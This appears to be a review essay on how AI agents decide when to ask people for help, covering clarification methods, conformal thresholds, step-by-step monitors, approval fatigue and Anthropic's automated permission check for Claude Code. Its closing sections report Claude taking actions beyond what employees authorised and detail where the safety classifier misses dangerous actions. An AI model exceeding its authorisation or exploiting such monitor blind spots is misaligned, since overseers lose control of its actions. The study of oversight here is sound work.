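*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that estimates the value of a question before asking it. A language model first lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then proposes questions. For each one, it simulates the user's reply under each interpretation, updates the weights, drafts the action it would then take, and scores that action. The average score, minus the cost of the exchange, is the value of asking. REVOIR compares this with the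 value of acting at once and takes the better option. If the user can correct the agent afterwards, the value of acting includes a second attempt after a simulated correction.

The researchers first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. One language model played the user, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. Messages that exceeded a word budget incurred a penalty that grew with their length. In one version of the test, the agent's answer ended the conversation, and in the other, the user could correct it. The table gives averages per conversation for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

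| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions + corrections, corrections allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 + 1.3 | 0.562 |
| Ask until entropy is low enough | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.541 |
| ReAct, a standard prompting method | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |

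With the smallest budget, REVOIR asked half as many questions as the entropy rule and scored slightly higher. It scored no better than ReAct but asked fewer questions. All the scores lie in a narrow range, from 0.495 for answering without any questions to 0.619 for an agent that already knew the right answer. With the larger models Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, however, ReAct asked very little and scored clearly lower than REVOIR. GPT-5.4-mini still asked very few questions at reasoning efforts above its low setting.

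The second task was cooking in a simulated household described in text. The agent might have to "prepare an omelet for breakfast" for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also satisfied about 6 percentage points more of the preferences than an agent that always asked.

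About half of the gain over the trained model came from showing REVOIR other users' preferences as examples. Without these examples, it satisfied 50–52% of preferences, about the same as always asking, but with one-eleventh as many questions. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1, so REVOIR probably stopped asking because it estimated that further answers would add little. It also had the advantage of choosing its questions and plans using an estimate of the same measure that the benchmark scores.

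### Acting first and accepting corrections

When the user could correct it, REVOIR cut its questions from 5.6 to 2.6 at the largest budget, relied on an average of 1.3 corrections, and scored slightly better (right-hand columns of the question-answering results). At the smallest budget it also asked fewer questions, but questions and corrections together rose from 1.9 to 2.2. The entropy rule, which ignores corrections, went from 3.9 questions to 9.9.

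Acting first can save the user time because they have to reply only if the agent gets it wrong. Suppose that an answer and a correction each take the user 5 minutes and the agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong. Asking first takes 5 minutes of the user's time every time, while guessing takes 1.5 minutes on average. In the threshold rule, the loss *L* is now just the time the correction takes. If a correction takes no longer than an answer and works equally well, *c*/*L* is at least 1 and asking first never saves time.

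Corrections help only if the user can see that something is wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to judge finished conversations as if they had been the user. They accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, and several of those answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users might therefore leave more mistakes uncorrected than the simulated user did, which would make guessing more harmful.

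An agent can sometimes avoid choosing between asking and guessing by covering several interpretations in one answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the question about Santa by listing the actors from several versions of the film, and with answers like this it outscored the methods that asked questions. The scoring did not penalise the extra text the user had to read. This approach works for film trivia, but not when the agent must send a contract to only one of several people named Sam.

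### When one threshold is not enough

An agent with one uncertainty threshold treats any two actions with the same chance of failure alike. Tang and colleagues give conditions under which this is optimal. Everything is fixed except the probability *p* that the user needs help, and the value of each option is a linear function of *p*. The best option at any *p* is the one with the highest line. If the options can be ordered so that the slopes never decrease, the best choice moves through that order in one direction as *p* rises, changing only where two lines cross.

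With only two options, acting and asking, this gives the threshold above. Acting has value −*pL*, which falls as *p* rises, and asking has the constant value −(*c* + *rL*). The two values are equal at *p* = *c*/*L* + *r*. A third option, such as refusing the task, can add a second threshold, or it may never be the best choice.

The threshold stays the same only if *L*, *c* and *r* do. An agent that both renames files and pays invoices faces different losses from each task, so it needs a different threshold for each. The chance that help will work also varies. Suppose that Matsnev's shopping agent is making two purchases, each with a 30% chance of failure and a loss of 100, and that asking costs 5. Asking cuts the chance of failure to 2% where the user has not named a colour, but only to 28% where the agent is confusing similar products. A request therefore reduces the expected cost from 30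 to 7 in the first purchase but raises it to 33 in the second. No threshold on the chance of failure can separate the two purchases, because that chance is 30% in both.

The best threshold can also change as the agent works, because the agent may soon learn whether it needs help. Shaikh simulated 40,000 problems in which a small model produced up to 40 tokens, each giving a clue about whether its answer would be right. Under a rule that compared handing over at once with finishing alone and ignored the clues still to come, the model handed over 68% of problems, mostly at the first token, and 93.4% of the final answers were correct. Under the optimal rule, the model waited for more clues. For most of the run, it handed over only if its chance of success fell below a limit that rose from 2% to 8%, and at the last token the limit jumped to 75%. This rule led to handovers on 40% of problems and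 correct final answers on 96.0%, and used less computation.

But a single constant threshold, tuned on the simulation, got 95.8% right with the same amount of computation as the optimal rule. In this case the main mistake was a badly placed threshold, and varying the threshold over time added little. Waiting is also safe in the simulation because the model affects nothing until it gives its final answer, but an agent that sends emails as it works has less reason to wait.

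Fallible answers can upset the single threshold as well. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, study an agent that remembers a user's preferences and then reads a statement that contradicts them. The user may have changed their mind, or an attacker may have planted the statement in a document. If the agent's best guess would be wrong with probability *e*, a question costs κ and the answer is wrong with probability ε, the agent should ask when

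e > κ + ε

This is the earlier rule with a loss of 1. If a question costs 0.05 and one answer in ten is wrong, the agent should ask when its best guess has more than a 15% chance of being wrong. The best guess between two explanations is wrong at most half the time, so a question is not worth asking if κ + ε exceeds 0.5.

The proof assumes that the two explanations are equally likely before the agent asks, and that the answer is wrong equally often whichever is true. If users tend to say yes without thinking, the second assumption fails, and the risk of relying on the answer depends on which explanation the agent already favours. The proof also assumes that the agent follows the answer even against strong evidence. An agent that combined the answer with its own evidence would gain more from asking and could have reason to ask more often. Hossain and colleagues admit that their argument is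 partly circular, since they define a real change of mind partly by what the user confirms when asked. In their tests, the agent's questions had a precision of 79% and a recall of 70%. They set its threshold so that it would ask at most once in every twelve interactions, rather than deriving the threshold from κ and ε.

### Who sets the costs

A budget like that is easier to set than a cost for every failure. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that the cost of a rejection is hard to define in some applications. It describes an alternative in which the operator limits the error rate among the cases the machine handles and lets it handle as many as possible within that limit. But a limit on requests or errors still implies a judgement about costs. In the table of 1,000 decisions, choosing the middle threshold makes sense only if avoiding a failure is worth between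 about 17 and 50 minutes.

If nobody states the costs, the threshold depends on the agent's own habits. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment was toxic. They told each model how accurate a simple predictor was in similar cases, then let it act on its own prediction or hand the decision to a person. They estimated that GPT-5-mini would hand over half its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it was 91%. Under the cost rule, GPT-5-mini behaved as if a mistake were about twice as bad as a request, and GPT-5-nano as if it were eleven times as bad. For two models the estimate was above 100%, which no ratio of costs can justify.

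Stating the costs helps some models. When the researchers added that a wrong decision cost four times as much as a request, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and asking rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% with more reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B barely improved until it could also reason at length, when its share rose from 62% to 79%. After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of decision absent from its training. But the prompt still included the prediction's likely accuracy, which was harder for Qwen to estimate than the calculation was to do. Without that figure, Qwen made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

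The person who sets the values for the losses from asking and failing may not be the one who bears those losses. The user spends the time answering, but if an agent sends medical records to the wrong address, the patient suffers most of the loss. A user who thinks only of their own time will set *L* too low. A company that is liable for the damage but does not pay for its customers' time has an incentive to make the agent ask too often.

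### When the failure probability is wrong

Suppose an agent underestimates its chance of failure by 5 percentage points. With the costs used earlier and a loss of 10 minutes, it should ask when the chance of failure reaches 52%, but it waits until 57%. With a loss of 1,000 minutes, it should ask at 2.5% but waits until 7.5%. The error adds at most half a minute to the expected time per decision in the first case and 50 minutes in the second. Shaikh proves more generally that when the threshold is set by cost, the average extra cost is at most *L* times the average error in the estimated probability, so the estimate needs to be most accurate when the loss is largest.

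If the agent is always overconfident by the same amount, the operator can lower the threshold to compensate. This does not work for failures that look like successes. In Shaikh's simulation, when 30% of the problems the small model would get wrong showed the same signs as problems it would get right, overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The small model also handed over fewer problems, 37% instead of 47%, although it needed more help.

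An operator can choose a threshold without trusting the agent's probabilities. The cost totals for the 1,000 decisions depend only on the counts of requests and missed failures, which a developer can get from past cases with known outcomes. Those cases must resemble future ones and include enough failures to count.

### Fixed rules for rare catastrophes

Neither approach works well for a loss that is enormous and rare. Suppose an agent's mistake could destroy records worth a million minutes, about nine years of one person's work. The agent asks for approval, which takes the person 5 minutes, and the person misses one bad action in five. The records are then lost only if the agent makes a mistake and the person misses it, so *r* is 0.2*p* and no longer sets a minimum for the threshold. Asking is worthwhile if *p* is above 5 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000,000), or about 1 in 160,000. A developer would need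 to watch hundreds of thousands of similar actions to learn whether the agent can recognise a risk that small, and the score would have to be correct in the unusual cases that cause disasters.

In such cases a fixed rule, such as always asking before erasing a backup, loses very little, because the agent would nearly always have to ask anyway. The rule also does not depend on the agent's confidence. Tang and colleagues go further and argue that lack of permission should not be treated as a cost, because a large enough expected benefit could then outweigh it. Their agent first rules out any action that it has no verified permission to take, or that has too high a chance of severe loss, and weighs costs only among the remaining actions. The permission check needs no probability, but the limit on severe loss again requires estimating very small chances.

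Fixed rules also have drawbacks. In the table of 1,000 decisions, going from the low threshold to asking every time adds 640 requests to prevent 10 failures, so a rule that covers too many ordinary actions produces many requests for each failure it prevents. Someone also has to foresee the dangerous action and describe it. A rule about erasing backups, for example, does not stop an agent from overwriting them with empty files. And if the person approves every request without reading it, *r* is as high as *p*, so the agent has taken five minutes of their time without preventing any failures.

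## Setting the threshold to guarantee a success rate

An operator who would rather set a success rate than quantify the harm of failures can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a target, such as completing 85% of tasks correctly, into a threshold. The method needs a calibration set, which is a collection of past cases with known right answers. Ren and colleagues developed KnowNo, which was, to their knowledge, the first application of conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model.

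### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Given the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave", the robot goes through four steps.

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four different next steps, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". The program labels them A to D and adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the program reads off the probability of each letter. Every answer is one letter long, so a wordy plan is at no disadvantage. The probability of a whole written plan would shrink with each extra word.
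3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold. These options form the prediction set.
4. If the set holds one option, the robot carries it out. If it holds several, the robot shows them to the person and asks which one to take.

To find the threshold, Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios and marked the correct option in each, which took about an hour and a half. Each scenario gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means that the model found the right answer implausible. The program sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

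⌈(N + 1) × (1 − ε)⌉

where N is the number of scenarios, ε is the error level, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 scenarios and an error level of 15%, this is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so the program takes the 341st smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.80. The threshold is then 1 − 0.80, or 0.20. If the model gives the metal bowl 55% and the plastic bowl 45%, both options pass and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 93% and the metal one 5%, the robot goes ahead.

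The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 341/401 chance, just over 85%, of being no higher than the 341st smallest old score. When that happens, the correct option is in the prediction set, and either the robot takes it or the person picks it. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

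This 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have drawn. A particular set of 400 may by luck contain unusually easy scenarios, and about one set in a hundred would give a true success rate below 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter version, which gives 99% confidence that the set they drew leads to a success rate of at least 85%. With 400 scenarios, this means taking roughly the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. More options then pass the threshold, so the robot asks for help more often. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the same choice for programs that monitor language models, where the stronger guarantee requires a more conservative threshold and usually a larger calibration set.

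### Tasks with several steps

An 85% success rate at each step would give a lower rate for whole tasks, because failures accumulate. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks. For each past task, the program takes the lowest probability that the model gave to the correct option at any step. A task with probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.70 counts as 0.35. The program then finds the threshold as before and applies it at every step. If a new task's lowest probability meets the threshold, all the others do too, so in at least 85% of tasks the correct option is in the prediction set at every step.

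The guarantee treats each task as a single case, so the steps within it can depend on one another in any way. It also holds when the robot makes mistakes, even though the calibration tasks contain only correct steps and never cover the situations that follow a mistake. The robot leaves the correct path only after a prediction set has missed the correct option, and such a task already counts as a failure within the 15% allowance. However, this approach leads to extra requests on longer tasks. The lowest of ten probabilities tends to be smaller than the lowest of three, so longer tasks lower the threshold and more options pass at every step.

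When a step has several acceptable options, KnowNo calibrates on the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. The guarantee holds only if the person also picks that option, so the robot lists the options from most to least probable and asks the person to choose the first acceptable one.

### What KnowNo achieved

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step version of KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model was given. The target success rate was 75%. They ran 50 trials with KnowNo and 50 with Simple Set, a method that adds options from the most probable down until their probabilities sum to a chosen level.

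| Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Help nearly doubled the completion rate, but the person could rarely leave the robot alone for a whole trial. These figures are close to what we would expect if requests were independent across steps. A robot that asks at 58% of steps would then ask at least once in 1 − 0.42³, or 93%, of three-step trials.

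Simple Set matched KnowNo's plans only because the researchers had searched in simulation for the setting that would do so, a nominal success rate of 58%. Set to the actual target of 75%, it asked for help at 87% of steps. An owner without a simulator would have had no way to find the 58% setting.

In a second experiment, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen with a target success rate of 85%. It had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan, so the 85% target doesn't apply to failures in execution, such as dropping a bowl.

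Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen scenarios without the robot, using GPT-3.5, a weaker model for this purpose. It favoured options D and E over A and B regardless of their content. It still reached 87%, but it asked for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for the original model. When a model scores the options badly, the calibration scores are high and scattered, which lowers the threshold and lets more wrong options into the prediction set. If a model always gave every option the same probability, KnowNo would meet any target, but only by putting every option in every set and always asking for help.

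### A better score and fewer requests

Liang and colleagues kept the guarantee and tried to improve the score. They gave a language model 400 training tasks with the valid options for each, and had it explain why those options were valid. For a new task, the program finds the three stored explanations whose instructions are most similar and adds them to the prompt, and the model reasons about the new task in the same way. In the direct version, the model then names the options it considers valid. In the conformal version, the program builds a prediction set from the model's probabilities for the option letters, as KnowNo does. Both versions ask for help if more than one option remains.

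The table shows results with GPT-4 on 200 household tasks, many of them involving safety. As before, the over-ask rate is the share of unambiguous tasks in which the robot was uncertain, and the over-step rate is the share of wrong choices among those it was certain about. A task was a success if the options the robot kept included the one the user wanted. Both conformal methods had a target success rate of 85%. "Exact set" is the share of tasks in which the robot kept all the valid options and no others.

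| Method | Success | Help rate | Over-ask rate | Over-step rate | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 93.0% |
| Plain prompt, direct | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% | 73.5% |

KnowNo met its target to within sampling error, but it asked for help on about half of the unambiguous tasks and was still wrong more than a third of the time when it acted alone. The introspective version met the same target with far fewer unnecessary requests. Its explanations moved probability towards the correct options, which lowered the calibration scores and raised the threshold, so fewer irrelevant options passed it. The difference was larger with GPT-3.5, where both methods succeeded about 85% of the time, but KnowNo asked needlessly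 on 88.5% of unambiguous tasks and the introspective method on 9.0%. The guarantee limits how often the robot fails, but how much help it needs to stay within that limit depends on the quality of the score.

The published rates are not fully consistent. One of the other methods over-asked on 1.3% of unambiguous tasks, which requires at least 75 such tasks. But the direct introspective version asked about 135 of the 200 tasks without over-asking once, so at most 65 could be unambiguous. Small differences in the table therefore deserve little weight, though a gap as wide as 51.3% to 6.4% is unlikely to come from a miscount.

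The direct version doesn't guarantee a success rate, but it made fewer errors of both kinds. Its 96.5% success rate was higher partly because the other method was calibrated for only 85%. But changing the threshold on the same score would have reduced one error and increased the other, while the direct version reduced both. The model's written judgement about which options were valid seems to have been more accurate than the probabilities it assigned to the option letters.

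The direct methods have no protection against poor judgement by the model. On a test of only safety-critical tasks, the plain prompt's success rate fell to 55%, and the rate for a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning fell from 87.5% to 47%. KnowNo stayed at 83%, and the direct introspective version reached 93%. A developer who had tested the plain prompt only on the mixed tasks would have had no warning of the drop.

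### When future cases differ from past ones

The rank argument fails if new cases do not resemble the calibration cases, and ordinary changes are enough to cause this. *INSIGHT* (2025), a study of when robots should call for help, treats the guarantee as formally valid only if the training, calibration and test data all come from the same distribution. Its test of a changed distribution involved only moving objects, turning them or adding new ones. The rank argument also fails if the person gives wrong answers, since KnowNo counts every answer as correct.

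Success rates may fall only slightly on unfamiliar tasks. Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on 100 tasks with unfamiliar scenes and instructions, with a target success rate of 85%. It succeeded on 80% with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4, and with so few tasks the shortfall could be chance. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses successful past runs to set thresholds for robot failure alarms. Its failure scores looked similar in successful runs of familiar and unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that the thresholds also suit the unfamiliar ones. But these results come from particular tests, and the guarantee itself does not cover unfamiliar tasks.

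One repair is to give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, built a safety check for agents that operate a phone. A model scores the risk of each tap or swipe before it happens. Actions below the threshold go ahead, and for the rest another model decides whether to ask the user, think again or stop. The threshold comes from conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that can limit the average of other kinds of loss. The program picks the highest threshold at which

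(harmful calibration actions that would go ahead + 1) ÷ (calibration actions + 1)

stays within the risk budget. With 1,075 calibration actions and a budget of 5%, as in one of their experiments, at most 52 harmful actions may pass.

If banking apps make up 5% of the calibration actions but 20% of the actions in real use, Feng and colleagues give each banking case a weight of about four, within set limits. This corrects for a changed mix of apps, but it doesn't help with an app that has no calibration cases, or with a banking app whose "Confirm" button has moved since the data was collected. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that methods of this kind are well developed in theory but hard to use, because calculating the weights requires comparing how likely a situation is in calibration with how likely it is in real use. App frequencies can be counted, but the probability of a particular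 screenshot is much harder to estimate.

A risk budget does not limit unnecessary interventions, and CORA's rate of them varied greatly between tests. It was 0.42% on ordinary phone tasks and 19.23% on tasks designed to lead to harm. On MobileRisk, a test set from other researchers, the false-alarm rate was 53.92% and recall was 76.47%.

### When an average hides failures

An agent with an 85% success rate over all tasks could succeed on 95% of the easy four-fifths and only 45% of the remaining fifth. KnowNo's results with GPT-3.5 show a smaller gap, with 90.5% success on a set of unambiguous tasks and 84.5% on ambiguous ones.

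*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) raises the same problem for agents that call software tools. When an agent sends a payment, it fills in several fields, and the average error across them can look fine even if the account number is wrong too often. The paper proposes calibrating separately for each role a field plays, such as recipient, account or credential. Getting enough data for this is difficult. Under the quantile rule above, an error level of 1% requires at least 99 labelled calibration cases for every role, including the rare ones that matter most. With exactly 99, the threshold for a role depends on its single worst case.

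*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) estimates reliability separately for each case. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system finds the 128, 256 or 512 calibration cases with the most similar confidence levels and calculates how often the answer was right. It subtracts one margin for differences between those cases and the current one, and another for chance. The system acts if the result is high enough. If the result is still too low after the last round, a person reviews the question.

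This comes closer to a guarantee about the case at hand, but it holds only if the allowance for dissimilar neighbours is large enough and the confidence levels leave out little that matters about the debate. The allowances also lower the reliability that can be claimed. With the settings in the experiments, the allowance for chance alone is 7.6 percentage points with 512 neighbours, so even if all 512 answers were right, the claimed reliability could be only about 92%.

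On the datasets where the system acted on a substantial share of questions, it made only 9–12% of the errors that its budget allowed. This was to be expected, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the budgets that allowed the most automation while using no more than a tenth of the allowed errors on training data. These settings could not guarantee an error rate of 1%, even if the system's actual error rate was lower.

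### Guaranteeing recall

KnowNo limits failures as a share of all tasks, so an agent that is usually competent can meet the limit easily. In the invented table of 100 tasks, the agent needed help with 20. It could miss 15 of those and ask for help with only 5, a recall of 25%, and still meet an 85% target by getting 85 tasks right.

CORA's budget has a similar weakness. Feng and colleagues say a 1% budget means that no more than 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula divides by all the actions the agent proposes. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions and carries out 400, ten of them harmful, it stays within the budget even though 2.5% of the actions it carried out were harmful.

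Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, set a limit on the share of useful requests that the agent fails to make (1 minus recall). A request is useful if help would make the agent's output materially better. They prove that the agent meets this limit with the fewest requests by asking whenever the probability that help would improve the output is above a threshold.

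Their algorithm needs no calibration set and adjusts the threshold as the agent works. The agent learns whether help would have been useful only when it asks, so it sometimes asks at random when the score is below the threshold, to find cases it would otherwise miss. If it does this 10% of the time, each useful request found this way counts as ten, to account for the nine it missed. The algorithm lowers the threshold when it finds such cases and raises it when requests above the threshold prove useful.

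The guarantee holds even if future cases don't resemble past ones, because the threshold keeps adjusting. But most of the random requests are unnecessary by design, and the formal limit tightens slowly. If the agent asks at random 10% of the time, the main term of the proven limit at 95% confidence allows the missed share to exceed its target by 59 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which help was useful, and by about 6 points after 100,000.

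In experiments, the share of useful requests that the algorithm missed settled near its target much sooner. Kiyani and colleagues tried three language models on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics. They first let each model decide when to get help, then set the algorithm's target to the share that the model had missed. With a score learned from feedback during the run, the algorithm used less help than the model had used on its own in all 12 combinations of model and task. With the model's stated confidence as the score, it sometimes used much more. As in KnowNo, the algorithm controls the share of misses, and the score determines how many requests that takes.

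The feedback was unusually good, because in three of the four tasks the researchers could check both outputs against a known answer. In ordinary work, someone would have to judge whether the help had made a difference. The algorithm also treats every request as an equal burden.

### Guarantees over a long run

False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks an agent at every step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) controls the false-alarm rate for the whole run with a method similar to KnowNo's. It records the highest warning score from each successful past run, then sets the threshold so that few of these peaks exceed it. A successful run raises a false alarm only if its peak crosses the threshold, so the method works for any number of steps and doesn't require them to be independent.

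Their warning score compares how likely the scores so far would be in a failing run and in a successful one. They estimate this ratio from a few hundred past runs. To be 99% confident that no more than 1% of successful runs will set off an alarm, they would need at least 459 successful runs to set the threshold. With fewer, the procedure never raises an alarm. For 95% confidence and a 5% rate, 59 runs are enough. The same method can limit missed failures instead if the threshold is set using past runs that failed.

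Limiting both errors at once is harder, because a threshold can satisfy both limits only if the score separates failing runs from successful ones well enough. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on both errors for a monitor that stops a run instead of asking for help. The monitor uses simple rules about events such as failed tool calls and repeated actions. It keeps a running total that starts at 1, rises by about 7% at each step where a rule applies and falls by about 23% at every other step. The monitor stops the run when the total reaches 100. This would take 73 steps even if a rule applied at every step, so the protection against false alarms delays the warning.

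Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 runs of a small coding agent, 98 of which would have failed. It stopped 29 of the failing runs, a recall of about 30%, and 3 of the 22 successful ones, a false-alarm rate of about 14%. Of the runs it stopped, 91% were failures, compared with 82% of all runs. The monitor still reduced the amount of text the agent used by about a third. Its recall was low partly by choice, because the settings allowed the learning procedure to ignore up to 60% of failing runs while it looked for rules that separated the rest from the successful ones.

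In some systems, a small model can pass a question to a larger one, which can pass it to a person, with a separate check at each stage. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that earlier guarantees do not show how much each stage adds to the system's total errors. If each model may accept wrong answers to 5% of all questions, the system may get 10% wrong without a person seeing any of those questions.

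## How the person who answers changes the trade-off

KnowNo's guarantee counts every answer from the person as correct, and the cost rule gives the helper a fixed failure rate, *r*. But people have limited attention, and how carefully they read a request may depend on how many they have already answered. An unnecessary request then takes up the person's time and can also make them less careful with the next necessary one. This is usually called approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both see it as a core weakness of asking people to approve actions one at a time.

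### How closely people read approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to program with Claude Code, which at the time asked its user before running most commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

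Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% refused after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic ran the same commands past an automated check, which blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The check therefore let 116 through, and the testers refused 6 of those, or about 5%. Having these testers review everything the check allowed would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

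Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default in its own product. The testers had no code of their own to protect, which may have made them careless, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random. If it depended on the tester's pace, people who click through quickly would be overrepresented among those who had already answered 50 prompts. Anthropic also gives no figure for how often the testers refused safe commands, so it is hard to tell how much judgement the late refusals involved.

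In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one command in a hundred were dangerous, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently push back on some requests. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command.

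Users can also turn off the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In those sessions, the agent doesn't request approval for any of the actions that need it, whatever threshold its developer set.

### Asking less and stopping more

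When the helper can miss dangers, the share of dangerous actions stopped is the agent's recall multiplied by the share of flagged dangers that the helper catches. Suppose one agent flags every dangerous command but also so many safe ones that its helper catches, and stops, only 5% of the dangerous ones. A second agent flags only 60% of the dangerous commands but asks so rarely that its helper catches 17% of those flagged, which stops 0.60 × 0.17, or about 10%, of all dangerous commands. The second agent is worse by the measures used so far because its recall is lower, but it stops about twice as many dangerous commands. At that 17% catch rate, it would stay ahead until its recall fell below 5/17, or about 29%.

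The same effect changes the best threshold for the 1,000 invented decisions, 100 of which would fail without help. The helper's catch rates below are also invented.

| Policy | Requests | Failures flagged | Share the helper catches | Failures stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 60 | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Middle threshold | 160 | 70 | 70% | 49 |
| Low threshold | 360 | 90 | 40% | 36 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 100 | 15% | 15 |

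When this helper answers, the low threshold prevents no more failures than the high one, even though it leads to six times as many requests. If each failure wastes 100 minutes, the low threshold loses the least time overall when help always works, but with this helper the middle threshold does, at 5,900 minutes compared with 8,200 for the low threshold.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) produced a similar curve by simulation, using 125 possible actions by a coding agent, 83 of them labelled as needing approval or blocking. A language model scored the risk of each action, and a threshold decided which ones went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set number of requests, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When reliability began to fall after 25 requests, the best policy sent 64%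 of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 57% through. When it began to fall after 50, the best policy sent 72% of the actions.

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet fitted to real reviewers of agents. The simulation shows that asking about everything can be less safe than asking selectively, but developers can't use it to find the best rate of asking.

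### Letting a program approve routine actions

A developer can also reduce requests by having a program answer most of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automated check from the tester study. Some actions, such as reading files, need no check. For the rest, a fast filter decides yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic measured false alarms (safe actions blocked) and misses (dangerous actions allowed) on different sets of actions.

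| Version of the check | False alarms (10,000 real actions) | Misses (52 real dangerous actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 actions came from Anthropic employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The 52 were cases where Claude went beyond what an employee had authorised, and the 1,000 were generated attempts to send private data outside the company. The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the number of misses.

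The 17% represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or the company flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

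A false alarm from this check is much less disruptive than an unnecessary request to a person, because Claude usually responds to a block by finding another way to do the job. The user has to start approving actions again only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 200 actions would have 0.8 false alarms on average, compared with about 17 if the fast filter were used alone.

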